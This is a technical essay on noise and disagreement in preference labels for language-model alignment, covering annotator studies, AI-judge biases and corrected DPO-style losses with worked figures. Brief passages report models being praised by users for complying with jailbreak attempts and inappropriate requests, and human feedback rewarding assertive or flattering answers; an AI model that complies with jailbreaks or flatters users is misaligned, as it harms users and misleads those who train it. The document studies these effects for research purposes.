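Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets that had several annotators per pair. In MultiPref, the source of the necklace example, annotators also marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs. Three to five people scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5, and a difference of two points or more between two answers counted as a significant preference. HelpSteer2's public release leaves out the samples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues obtained the full set of annotations.

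A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

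The researchers drew up ten categories of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can diverge for several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
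| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The complexity category includes a request to explain Schrödinger's cat, where one answer mentions the Copenhagen interpretation and the other uses simpler terms. The last row covers hallucinations and other faults in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. Multiplying that row's share by the share of diverging pairs gives between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset.

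The study shows that most disagreements have a sensible explanation, but not that each annotator acted on it. The researchers inferred the causes from the text, and their categories don't include wrong clicks or skimmed answers. A careless choice between a long and a short answer would probably be classified as verbosity. The samples were also small, and the classifiers agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of about 0.6).

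Reward models did not detect these divisions reliably. Zhang and colleagues trained several from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One that predicts HelpSteer2's scores rated the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when they were strongly divided. When most annotators called a tie, the gap was 0.86. So when a reward model strongly favors the answer a label rejects, the label may still reflect one side of a real disagreement among annotators.

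They also tested whether the size of the gap could separate pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, using a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority vote. Models that predict a spread of rewards for each answer did better. One that estimates a mean and a variance scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred answer as accurately as a standard model. Disagreement can therefore be partly detected if the dataset keeps each annotator's labels.

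### Noise in AI-generated labels

AI judges declare a winner rather than a tie just as often. Zhang and colleagues measured this by giving a language model the judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark.

| Annotators' verdict | Winner declared, MultiPref | Winner declared, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
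| Strongly divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge consistently favoured certain kinds of response where people disagreed. When people were divided over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers were refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, and those that plainly said the model could not comply won 22%. For underspecified prompts, the judge scored answers covering several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and clarifying questions 6.9. A dataset labelled by this judge would have a clean, consistent label on every such pair and would not show that people disagreed.

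AI judges can give inconsistent answers when asked to repeat a close comparison. Yeh and colleagues cite a finding that when GPT-4 was asked repeatedly to choose between two subtly different answers, it sometimes picked each about half the time. Yeh and Li's benchmark suggests that its successor, GPT-4o, is also unreliable at identifying wrong labels. Flipping the labels that differed from GPT-4o's choices lowered the trained model's average score on all four datasets.

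AI labels can still produce better results than human ones by some measures. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports that on HH-RLHF, models trained on feedback from a model with only 125 million parameters could outperform models trained on the human labels. A large reward model did the scoring, so the result could reflect noise in the human labels or biases shared by the reward model and the model that gave the feedback.

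### Errors that annotators share

Some errors consistently favour the same kind of answer, and agreement rates can't reveal them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labellers who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by having language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. An answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived in it. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

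Preferences about length are harder to classify as error or disagreement, because a label that favours the longer answer may reflect a taste for detail or a mistaken belief that longer is better. Zhang and colleagues note earlier findings that annotators as a group lean towards longer answers, but verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in their own data.

Flattery raises the same difficulty, since users who gave a thumbs-up to GPT-4o's agreeable answers may really have liked them. Collecting more labels does not average out a bias that most annotators share.

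### Noise in ordinary user feedback

Users also give feedback during a conversation, by thanking the model, complaining or rephrasing a request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this feedback in two collections of real conversations. WildChat comes from a free chatbot service, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

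The rare praise was a questionable measure of quality. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, these prompts were also of lower quality than random prompts, and many were attempts to get around the model's safety training. In WildChat, the best-written prompts led to praise. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reinforce successful jailbreaks as well as good answers.

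Finding the feedback automatically adds more noise. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Complaints are more common than praise, and an obvious way to use them is to label the answer before the complaint as rejected and the revised answer after it as chosen. The researchers used a reward model to compare such answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The revised answer scored higher 58% of the time when the prompt included the complaint, but only 25% of the time when the prompt was the original request alone. Going by these scores, about three in four pairs would be mislabelled if the complaint were left out of the prompt.

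## Losses that correct for a known rate of wrong labels

A developer who knows that a share ε of the labels is wrong, but not which ones, can build this into the loss. There are two standard ways to do so. Eric Mitchell, a co-creator of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024. Both combine the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label. The formulas differ mainly in one sign, which makes cDPO leave the model less confident in the labels than plain DPO does, and rDPO more confident.

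### The two formulas

Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss at margin m. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the margin, so the loss for the opposite label is L(−m). The corrected losses are

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

rDPO loss = ((1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)) / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO applies label smoothing, an older technique from classification. With ε = 0.1, it treats every label as 90% right and 10% wrong. The name rDPO is less reliable than the formula: *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the smoothed loss, with the plus sign, and calls it rDPO. Anyone comparing results across papers should check the sign first.

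Both formulas become simpler with the identity L(−m) = L(m) + m, which follows from the definition of the logistic function. Substituting it gives

cDPO loss = L(m) + ε · m

rDPO loss = L(m) − (ε / (1 − 2ε)) · m

So cDPO is DPO with a penalty on the margin, and rDPO is DPO with a bonus for it.

The penalty gives cDPO a finite optimum. The slope of its loss is σ(m) − (1 − ε), which is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, or

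m = log((1 − ε) / ε)

This margin is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 0.41 for ε = 0.4. Training moves the model towards the chosen answer when its margin is below this value, and back towards the rejected answer when its margin is above it. Plain DPO has no such limit for a pair with a single label.

The bonus in rDPO cancels the average effect of random flips. Let m be the margin under the correct label. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, which gives a DPO loss of L(m), and wrong with probability ε, which gives L(−m) = L(m) + m. Flips therefore add εm to the loss on average. The bonus is ε / (1 − 2ε) times the margin of the recorded label. That margin averages (1 − ε)m − εm = (1 − 2ε)m, so the bonus averages εm. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call the loss unbiased because subtracting the bonus leaves, on average, L(m), the DPO loss on the correct label.

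Smoothing with ε = 0.1 in cDPO has the same average effect as flipping another 10% of the labels. Random flips at rate ε turn the DPO loss L(m) into L(m) + εm on average, which is exactly the cDPO loss on a correct label. In the earlier example of a 90% preference with 10% of labels flipped, the flips cut DPO's ideal margin from 2.20 to 1.52. cDPO reduces it further to 1.13, while rDPO restores it to 2.20.

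### Why anyone would smooth labels that are already noisy

Smoothing can help because it reduces the variance of the gradient. The label on a close comparison is almost random, and smoothing makes the resulting update smaller. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, work out the trade-off between bias and variance for one pair with one label. Without smoothing, the gradient is right on average but varies with the label. A smoothing constant of 0.5 removes this variance, but also all the information in the label. If annotators choose one answer with probability p, the constant that minimizes the expected squared error is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 1, 0.18 when p is 0.9 and 0.48 when p is 0.6. A single constant for the whole dataset, as in cDPO, is therefore too high for clear comparisons or too low for close ones.

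This calculation covers only one pair at a time, though. When many pairs affect the same parameters, their random errors partly cancel, but the bias from smoothing does not. Smoothing should therefore help most when data are scarce relative to the size of the model. Huang and colleagues tested it under those conditions, on simulated classification problems with nearly as many parameters as the data could support. Setting the constant to the smaller of p and 1 − p for each example gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing, but they used the true p, which is unknown for real preference pairs.

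rDPO makes the opposite choice, removing the bias and accepting more variance. For a given pair, flips make the DPO loss vary with a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)) · |m|. For rDPO that figure is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 5 at 40%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that dropping the division by 1 − 2ε leaves the optimum unchanged and keeps the variance bounded. But it also shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so the ratio of signal to noise stays where it was.

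### How hard each loss pushes

For all three losses, the weight on a pair's gradient can be written as a target minus σ(m), the model's current probability for the label. The target is 1 for DPO, 1 − ε for cDPO and (1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε) for rDPO.

| Loss | Gradient weight | Target at ε = 0.1 | Target at ε = 0.4 | Weight at ε = 0.4, m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| cDPO | σ(−m) − ε | 90% | 60% | 0.1 |
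| rDPO | σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε) | 112.5% | 300% | 2.5 |

At the start of training, the large differences between the methods in the last column are only differences in step size. Every margin is zero then, so each method gives all pairs the same weight, and the three gradients point in the same direction. Switching from DPO to rDPO at ε = 0.4 has the same effect on the first step as multiplying the learning rate by five. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale updates by the recent size of the gradient, remove most of this difference.

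Ray Chowdhury and colleagues describe rDPO as more aggressive than DPO because it moves faster in the right direction on correct labels and in the wrong direction on flipped ones. They argue that it makes faster progress on average because most labels are correct. This is true at a fixed learning rate, but a fair test of the correction would tune the learning rate separately for each loss.

The methods behave differently once the margins grow. When the model has correctly learned a comparison by a margin of 2, plain DPO gives a flipped label about seven times the weight of a correct one. With ε = 0.1, rDPO adds 0.125 to both weights, giving 1.01 for the flipped label and 0.24 for the correct one, a ratio of about four. cDPO subtracts 0.1 from both, giving 0.78 and 0.02, a ratio of about 41. cDPO's smoothing therefore increases the relative weight of flipped pairs, even though developers adopt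 it to protect against wrong labels. The flipped pairs can't move the model far, because the target margin is finite, but they help to keep it close to the reference model.

### A loss with no minimum

No model can reach a target probability of 112.5%, so the weight in rDPO never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4. Each pair therefore keeps pushing the model toward its label, however large the margin becomes.

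That does no harm if the gradients from the flipped labels counteract it by the right total amount, as they do on average. But in a finite dataset with one label per pair, a large model can learn to fit both the correct and the flipped labels. Every margin can then grow, so each pair's rDPO loss approaches −εm / (1 − 2ε) and the total falls without limit. Under plain DPO, the loss approaches zero and its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. Under cDPO with ε = 0.1, the loss on a pair reaches a minimum of 0.33, and increasing the margin further raises it. On a dataset that the model can memorize, rDPO therefore limits margin growth the least of the three, and cDPO the most.

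The proof of unbiasedness doesn't rule this out, because it averages over the flips while holding the model fixed. A model that has fitted the particular flips in its training data depends on them. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rule out the problem in their theory by assuming the parameters stay within a fixed bound. In practice, developers have to rely on short training runs.

Another loss uses the same ε and avoids the problem. It is the plain maximum-likelihood loss for labels with random flips:

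loss = −log((1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m))

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues start from the likelihood loss and show that cDPO is an upper bound on it. They reject both because neither averages to the clean DPO loss. That objection counts less against the likelihood loss, because its optimum is still the clean margin given unlimited data and the right ε. With ε = 0.1, its value always lies between 0.11 and 2.30, so no single label can dominate. At a margin of −5, the weight is 0.99 under DPO and 1.12 under rDPO, but 0.05 under the likelihood loss.

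The drawback is that a *correct* label also has almost no effect on training when the model strongly favors the other response, so a model that starts out confidently wrong may stay wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this loss, with a separate ε for each pair.

### What the correction costs in data

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far rDPO can fall short of the best possible model. It applies to log-linear policies, simplified models whose log-probabilities are linear in their parameters (apart from the normalizing term). With high probability, the shortfall in average reward is at most of the order of

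(√κ / (γ · β · (1 − 2ε))) · √(d / n)

Here n is the number of pairs and d the number of parameters. κ measures how well the reference model's answers cover the space of possible features, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the model can reach. Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for ordinary DPO on clean labels. They believe this was the first such bound.

The flip rate enters only through 1 / (1 − 2ε). Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, making up for that factor takes its square in data:

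| Flip rate ε | Factor in the error bound | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 2 | 4 times |
| 40% | 5 | 25 times |
| 45% | 10 | 100 times |

The same expression, 1 / (1 − 2ε)², appeared in Im and Li's analysis of plain DPO. It appears in both because flipped labels destroy information that no loss function can recover. rDPO corrects the size of what the model learns, but only more data makes the direction more certain, which agrees with the simulations by Luo and colleagues.

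The result assumes a log-linear policy, whose features are fixed. For a language model, this corresponds to training only the last layer. For neural networks in general, the bound on the parameters' error contains an extra term that more data does not remove. The coverage condition requires the reference model's answers to vary in every direction of the feature space. If the reference model never produces short answers, for example, the preference pairs contain no information about whether people like them.

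The bound is also far too loose to use for deciding how many pairs to collect. The required number of pairs grows with 1/γ², where γ is the slope of the logistic function. At a margin of 10, γ is about 0.000045 and 1/γ² is about 500 million. The bound is still useful for showing how the error scales with ε and n. It is an upper bound for rDPO, and there is no matching result for plain DPO on flipped labels, so the evidence that rDPO does better has to come from experiments.

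### Tests with 40% of the labels flipped

The main experiment by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used IMDb film reviews. GPT-2 Large had to continue the first 20 tokens of a review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier's score served as the true reward. The researchers generated four continuations per opening, formed all six pairs, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They trained on the remaining 10,000 pairs after flipping each label with probability 0.4. The table shows the average reward of new reviews.

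| Training step | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO | IPO | SLiC | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

rDPO matched training on clean labels throughout. DPO's score of 0.88 came with a standard deviation of 0.32 across reviews, which is about what one would see if roughly one review in eight were clearly negative and the rest clearly positive.

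cDPO did worse than making no correction, as the arithmetic above would suggest. If the true preference is certain and 40% of labels are flipped, DPO's ideal margin is 0.41, while cDPO with ε = 0.4 has an ideal margin of 0.08 and barely moves the model.

The result for rDPO is impressive, but the test conditions were favorable. The flips were uniform and independent, as rDPO's derivation assumes. The task was also easy. By the factor of 25 above, 10,000 pairs at 40% noise are equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which may well be enough to teach a model to sound positive. Training for 1,000 steps with 16 pairs per step goes through the data only 1.6 times, so the experiment didn't show what happens to rDPO when a model trains long enough to memorize its labels.

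The same corrections also work for the reward model in the two-stage pipeline. The researchers trained reward models on the flipped labels and then ran PPO for one pass through the data. PPO reached 0.99 with clean labels. With flipped labels, plain PPO reached 0.78, the smoothed version (cPPO) 0.87 and the unbiased version (rPPO) 0.94.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues report that cDPO fails to mitigate noise and that they saw similar results for PPO, but here smoothing clearly helped. One possible reason is that PPO can keep raising a reward whose scale has shrunk, whereas cDPO shrinks the margin in the language model itself. With PPO, smoothing would then reduce overfitting in the reward model without limiting the language model as much.

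They also trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues without adding noise. The true flip rate was unknown, so they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on a subset of the test set. They then used the same value for cDPO. They measured win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, and the table gives the percentage improvement over the starting model. Llama-2-13B-chat judged the answers from GPT-2 Large, and GPT-4 judged those from Llama-2-7B.

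| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The order is the same as on the film reviews, and it holds for two models and two judges. But the gains from rDPO are much smaller, and tuning ε only for rDPO gave it some advantage over cDPO. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* also found cDPO about one point behind DPO on ordinary data.

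### IPO and near-certain preferences

IPO (identity preference optimization) did almost exactly as well as cDPO in the film-review test. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to deal with labels that look too certain, not to correct for flipped labels.

DPO in effect maximizes the log-odds that an answer wins a comparison, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to its log-odds, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, although the second change hardly matters. If one answer always wins, its log-odds are infinite, and no value of β makes the penalty large enough to offset them. The ideal model then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, no matter how likely it was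 under the reference model.

Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples can make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer answer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and a single annotator will always appear unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this in practice because the reward model usually underfits such data, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

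IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. In terms of the margin, and up to a constant factor, the loss for one pair is

IPO loss = (m − 1/2)²

Every pair has the same target margin of 0.5. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this strengthens the training signal on pairs whose true reward gap is smaller than 0.5 and weakens it on pairs with a larger gap.

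Because IPO's target is finite, β again controls how far the model moves from the reference model. Suppose that the reference model gives two answers equal probability and everyone prefers the first. DPO's ideal model chooses the first answer 100% of the time at any β. IPO's ideal model chooses it with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. The researchers saw the same contrast when they trained on three possible answers for 18,000 steps. When one answer won all its comparisons, DPO gave it all the probability at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large. These toy experiments used no prompts and no language model, and the researchers left larger tests to later work.

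Both IPO and cDPO have a finite target margin. The two targets are equal when log((1 − ε)/ε) = 0.5, at ε ≈ 0.38. The film-review experiment used ε = 0.4, which probably explains why the two methods scored within 0.02 of each other at every checkpoint.

IPO and cDPO differ, however, in how they weight pairs that the model ranks opposite to the label. Under IPO, a pair's weight is proportional to 1 − 2m, so it keeps rising as the model ranks the pair more strongly against the label. At m = −2, the weight is five times its starting value. Under cDPO, the weight can never exceed 1 − ε. A label strongly opposed to the model's ranking therefore has more influence under IPO, which is a disadvantage if the label is wrong.

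Random flips affect IPO less than they affect DPO. On average they lower IPO's ideal margin from 0.5 to (1 − 2ε)/2, or 0.4 at a flip rate of 10%. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* measured the effect while training on mathematics problems. With clean labels, the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one reached 1,041 under DPO. With 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped, they stopped at 114, 97 and 64, while IPO's stayed stable. The formula for DPO's ideal margin predicts 29, 22 and 14 at β = 0.1. The measured values follow the same pattern but are larger, so the paper fits an extra factor of 4.4, which it attributes to pairs influencing each other through shared parameters.

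Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that their correction also applies to IPO, where it takes a simple form. Putting the IPO loss into the rDPO formula gives, apart from a constant, the squared distance between the margin and a new target of 1 / (2(1 − 2ε)), which is 0.63 at ε = 0.1 and 2.5 at ε = 0.4. Unlike rDPO, the corrected loss has a finite minimum even on a single label. Because the margin is β times the change in log-odds, raising the target this way is equivalent to using plain IPO with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε. A developer who tunes β for IPO is therefore already correcting for random flips, without knowing their rate.

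### When ε is wrong

The value of ε matters a lot for rDPO, and there is no good way to find it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that 0.05 to 0.2 (5–20%) covers most real annotation noise. The often-quoted range is higher, at 20–40%.

The table shows the ideal margin at different guesses of ε for the example of a 90% preference with 10% flips. In that example, 82% of the recorded labels favour the better answer and the correct margin is 2.20.

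| Assumed ε | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| 10% | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| 15% | 0.96 | 3.11 |
| 20% | 0.81 | No finite optimum |

The rDPO column uses the formula (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε), which gives the probability that rDPO's ideal model prefers an answer when a share q of the labels favours it and the assumed flip rate is ε. The result exceeds 100% when ε is larger than 1 − q, which is 18% here. Guessing ε too low is a mild error that leaves some of the shrinkage in place, but guessing too high can remove the limit on the margin, even with unlimited data.

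With smoothing, accuracy depends less on the constant chosen. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* added smoothing to SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, and varied the constant from 0.01 to 0.2. The final margins fell by almost a factor of five, but accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%.

The labels alone can't show whether a split comes from mistakes or honest disagreement, because both can produce the same shares. If an 82–18 split comes entirely from honest disagreement, rDPO with ε = 0.1 would shrink the real minority from 18% to 10%.

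Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε by validation accuracy on HH-RLHF, but this is of limited help because accuracy depends on the sign of the margin, and ε mainly changes its size.

Both losses also apply one flip rate to every pair, which assumes that errors are independent of content. Xu and colleagues call this assumption "ungrounded" and suggest that annotators make more mistakes on long answers, text that is hard to follow and answers of similar quality.

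When flip rates vary, a uniform correction can be too weak for noisy comparisons and too strong for clean ones. Suppose annotators flip 25% of labels on close comparisons, where the true preference is 60%, and 5% on obvious ones, where it is 95%. If the two kinds are equally common, the average flip rate is 15%, and a developer who could measure it would set ε = 0.15. For the close comparisons, rDPO's ideal probability is then 57%, still short of 60%. For the obvious ones it is 108%, so their margins grow without limit.

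Errors that favour one kind of answer are worse than random ones. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the poorer of two replies because it includes a link, even though the link doesn't work. Anthropic's crowdworkers often made similar choices. With ε = 0.1, rDPO raises the ideal model's preference for the poorer reply to 62.5%. cDPO lowers it to 58%, which still favours that reply.

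## Methods that reweight, filter or correct individual pairs

cDPO and rDPO apply one flip rate to every pair. Newer methods estimate separately for each pair how far to trust its label, and most of them do so from the margin m. If training on the other pairs has led the model to favour the answer that a label rejects, the label is suspicious. Plain DPO gives such a pair extra weight. These methods reduce its weight, drop it, or train partly on the opposite label.

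To compare these methods, suppose that in a batch of ten pairs the model agrees with nine labels by a margin of 2 and disagrees with the tenth by the same amount (m = −2). As before, DPO gives the tenth pair a weight of 0.88 and each of the others 0.12, so the tenth accounts for 45% of the total weight.

### Dr. DPO: less weight for high-loss pairs

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* introduced Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". Where DPO averages the losses L(m) = −log σ(m), Dr. DPO uses

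Dr. DPO loss = −β′ · log( average of exp(−L(m) / β′) )

The constant β′ is separate from β and defaults to 1. In the gradient, each pair's DPO weight is multiplied by exp(−L(m) / β′) divided by its average. At β′ = 1, this multiplier is the model's current probability for the label divided by the average probability. In the example, it is 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15 for the tenth pair and 0.88 / 0.80 = 1.09 for the others.

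Multiplying the Dr. DPO weights by the DPO weights gives 0.13 for all ten pairs. The default setting therefore cancels the extra weight that DPO gives to a suspicious pair, and the tenth pair's share of the total weight falls from 45% to 10%. At β′ = 0.5, the tenth pair would get about a seventh as much weight as each of the others. As β′ grows, Dr. DPO approaches plain DPO.

Distributionally robust optimization normally does the reverse. It minimizes the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. This reweighting favours high-loss pairs, so the multiplier is exp(+L(m) / β′). At β′ = 1, the tenth pair would have 55 times the weight of each of the other pairs, up from seven times under DPO. This makes sense when high-loss pairs are rare but genuine examples, but it concentrates training on them even when they are labelling errors.

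Dr. DPO's objective picks the reweighting that makes the labels look most likely, although the paper describes it as optimizing against the worst case. In the paper's toy example, with β′ = 0.1, a pair with a loss of 0.1 receives a weight of about 2, and a pair with a loss of 1.0 receives a weight of about 0. A worst-case reweighting would swap these weights. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does optimize against the worst case, using methods called WDPO and KLDPO, but it addresses a different problem, in which the people who labelled the training data mostly hold one preference and the eventual users may hold another.

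### ROPO: a bounded loss and a filter

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds a second term to the DPO loss:

ROPO loss = (4α / (1 + α)²) · ( L(m) + α · σ(−m) )

The added term σ(−m) is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. It can never exceed 1, so no single pair can dominate it. The weight on a pair's gradient becomes

(4α / (1 + α)²) · σ(−m) · (1 + α · σ(m))

With α = 14, the value used in the main experiments, this weight peaks close to m = 0 and falls to about a quarter of its peak as the model's ranking contradicts the label more strongly. In the example, the tenth pair has a weight of 0.59 and the others 0.40 each, so the tenth has 14% of the total weight.

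After a round of training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. If the ten pairs were the whole dataset, it would drop the tenth and also one of the nine whose labels match the model's ranking. The model then generates several new answers to each dropped prompt. ROPO pairs these with the two original answers, always labelling the original as chosen, and replaces the dropped pair with the candidate pair that has the lowest loss. Training then continues on the revised data.

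When Liang and colleagues used ROPO to train Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries with some labels flipped, 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth were flipped, compared with about 34% for DPO. They credit the ROPO loss with separating flipped pairs from clean ones, but both losses always fall as the margin m rises, so for any given model they rank the pairs identically. The difference must come from training. ROPO fits labels less strongly when they contradict the model's ranking, so flipped pairs keep lower margins and are easier to find.

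Liang and colleagues prove that a model trained only on the bounded term, with unlimited data, ends up preferring the majority's answer with certainty, whatever the flip rate below one half. Random flips then make no difference, but a 60–40 preference becomes 100–0. They keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities might avoid discrimination against minorities. Dr. DPO at its default setting behaves like the bounded term, since minimizing −log(average of σ(m)) over the whole dataset is equivalent to minimizing the average of σ(−m).

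### RE-PO: the probability that a label is right

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, treat the correctness of each label as a hidden variable. Every annotator has a reliability η, the probability that their recorded label matches the true preference. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a particular label is right is

w = η · σ(m) / ( η · σ(m) + (1 − η) · σ(−m) )

The log-odds of w equal m plus the log-odds of η. RE-PO then minimizes w · L(m) + (1 − w) · L(−m), which is the cDPO loss with each pair's smoothing constant set to 1 − w. After every batch, it moves each annotator's η a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in that batch.

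The main experiments start with η = 0.9, whose log-odds are 2.2. The tenth pair's log-odds are therefore 0.2, so w = 0.55, and the method still treats its label as slightly more likely right than wrong. For the other nine pairs, w is 0.985. The gradient weight, w − σ(m), is 0.43 for the tenth pair and 0.10 for each of the others. If one person labelled all ten pairs, the average w is 0.94 and η rises to 0.904.

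Cao and colleagues write that a low w turns training towards the opposite answer. Because w is recomputed at every step, this can happen only for annotators whose η has fallen below one half. When η is above one half, w is larger than σ(m), so each step still moves towards the recorded label, though more weakly than under DPO. In one of their examples, a prompt asks only for the number of a film's category. Both answers give the right number, but the rejected one adds a line of explanation, while the chosen one goes on to invent and solve a series of further problems. RE-PO gave this pair a w of 0.037. If η was still near 0.9, the pair's weight was about 0.03, compared with almost 1 under DPO, so RE-PO in effect ignored the label.

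For a fixed η, this step is identical to a step on the maximum-likelihood loss described earlier, with ε = 1 − η. RE-PO adds a way to estimate ε during training, separately for each annotator if the dataset identifies them. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true value if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. In a test with a small Qwen model and artificial noise, the estimates stayed close to the reliability measured against GPT-4o's labels.

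### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO* (posterior label correction), add the possibility that neither answer is clearly better. PLC-DPO first standardizes the margin by subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their running standard deviation. The result, z, enters three scores, shown here with the constants from the default settings:

clean: log a + z / 0.55

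flipped: log b − z / 0.55

tied: log c − |z| / 1.15

The constants a, b and c are starting weights for the three states. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives three shares, q₁, q₂ and q₃, which combine three losses:

corrected loss = q₁ · L(m) + q₂ · L(−m) + q₃ · log(1 + e^|m|)

The last term pulls the margin towards zero from either side. PLC-DPO finally mixes the corrected loss with plain DPO:

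final loss = (1 − g) · L(m) + g · corrected loss

The mixing weight g is zero when the three shares are equal and approaches its maximum of 0.85 as one share approaches 100%.

Cho and colleagues leave a, b and c out of their table of settings, so this calculation assumes 80%, 10% and 10%. If the running statistics match the batch, the average margin is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The tenth pair then has z = −3, a flipped share above 99.9% and g = 0.85. Its net weight is 0.15 × 0.88 − 0.85 × 0.12 = 0.03. PLC-DPO classifies the label as flipped with near certainty, but the pair barely moves the model. Because the model already favours the opposite answer, the reversed loss has only a small gradient, which roughly cancels the gradient of the remaining DPO loss. The effect is the same as using cDPO with a 15% chance that the label is right, which gives an ideal margin of about −1.7.

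| Method | Weight on the suspicious pair | Weight on each other pair | Suspicious pair's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.12 | 45% |
| RE-PO, η = 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 31% |
| ROPO, α = 14, before filtering | 0.59 | 0.40 | 14% |
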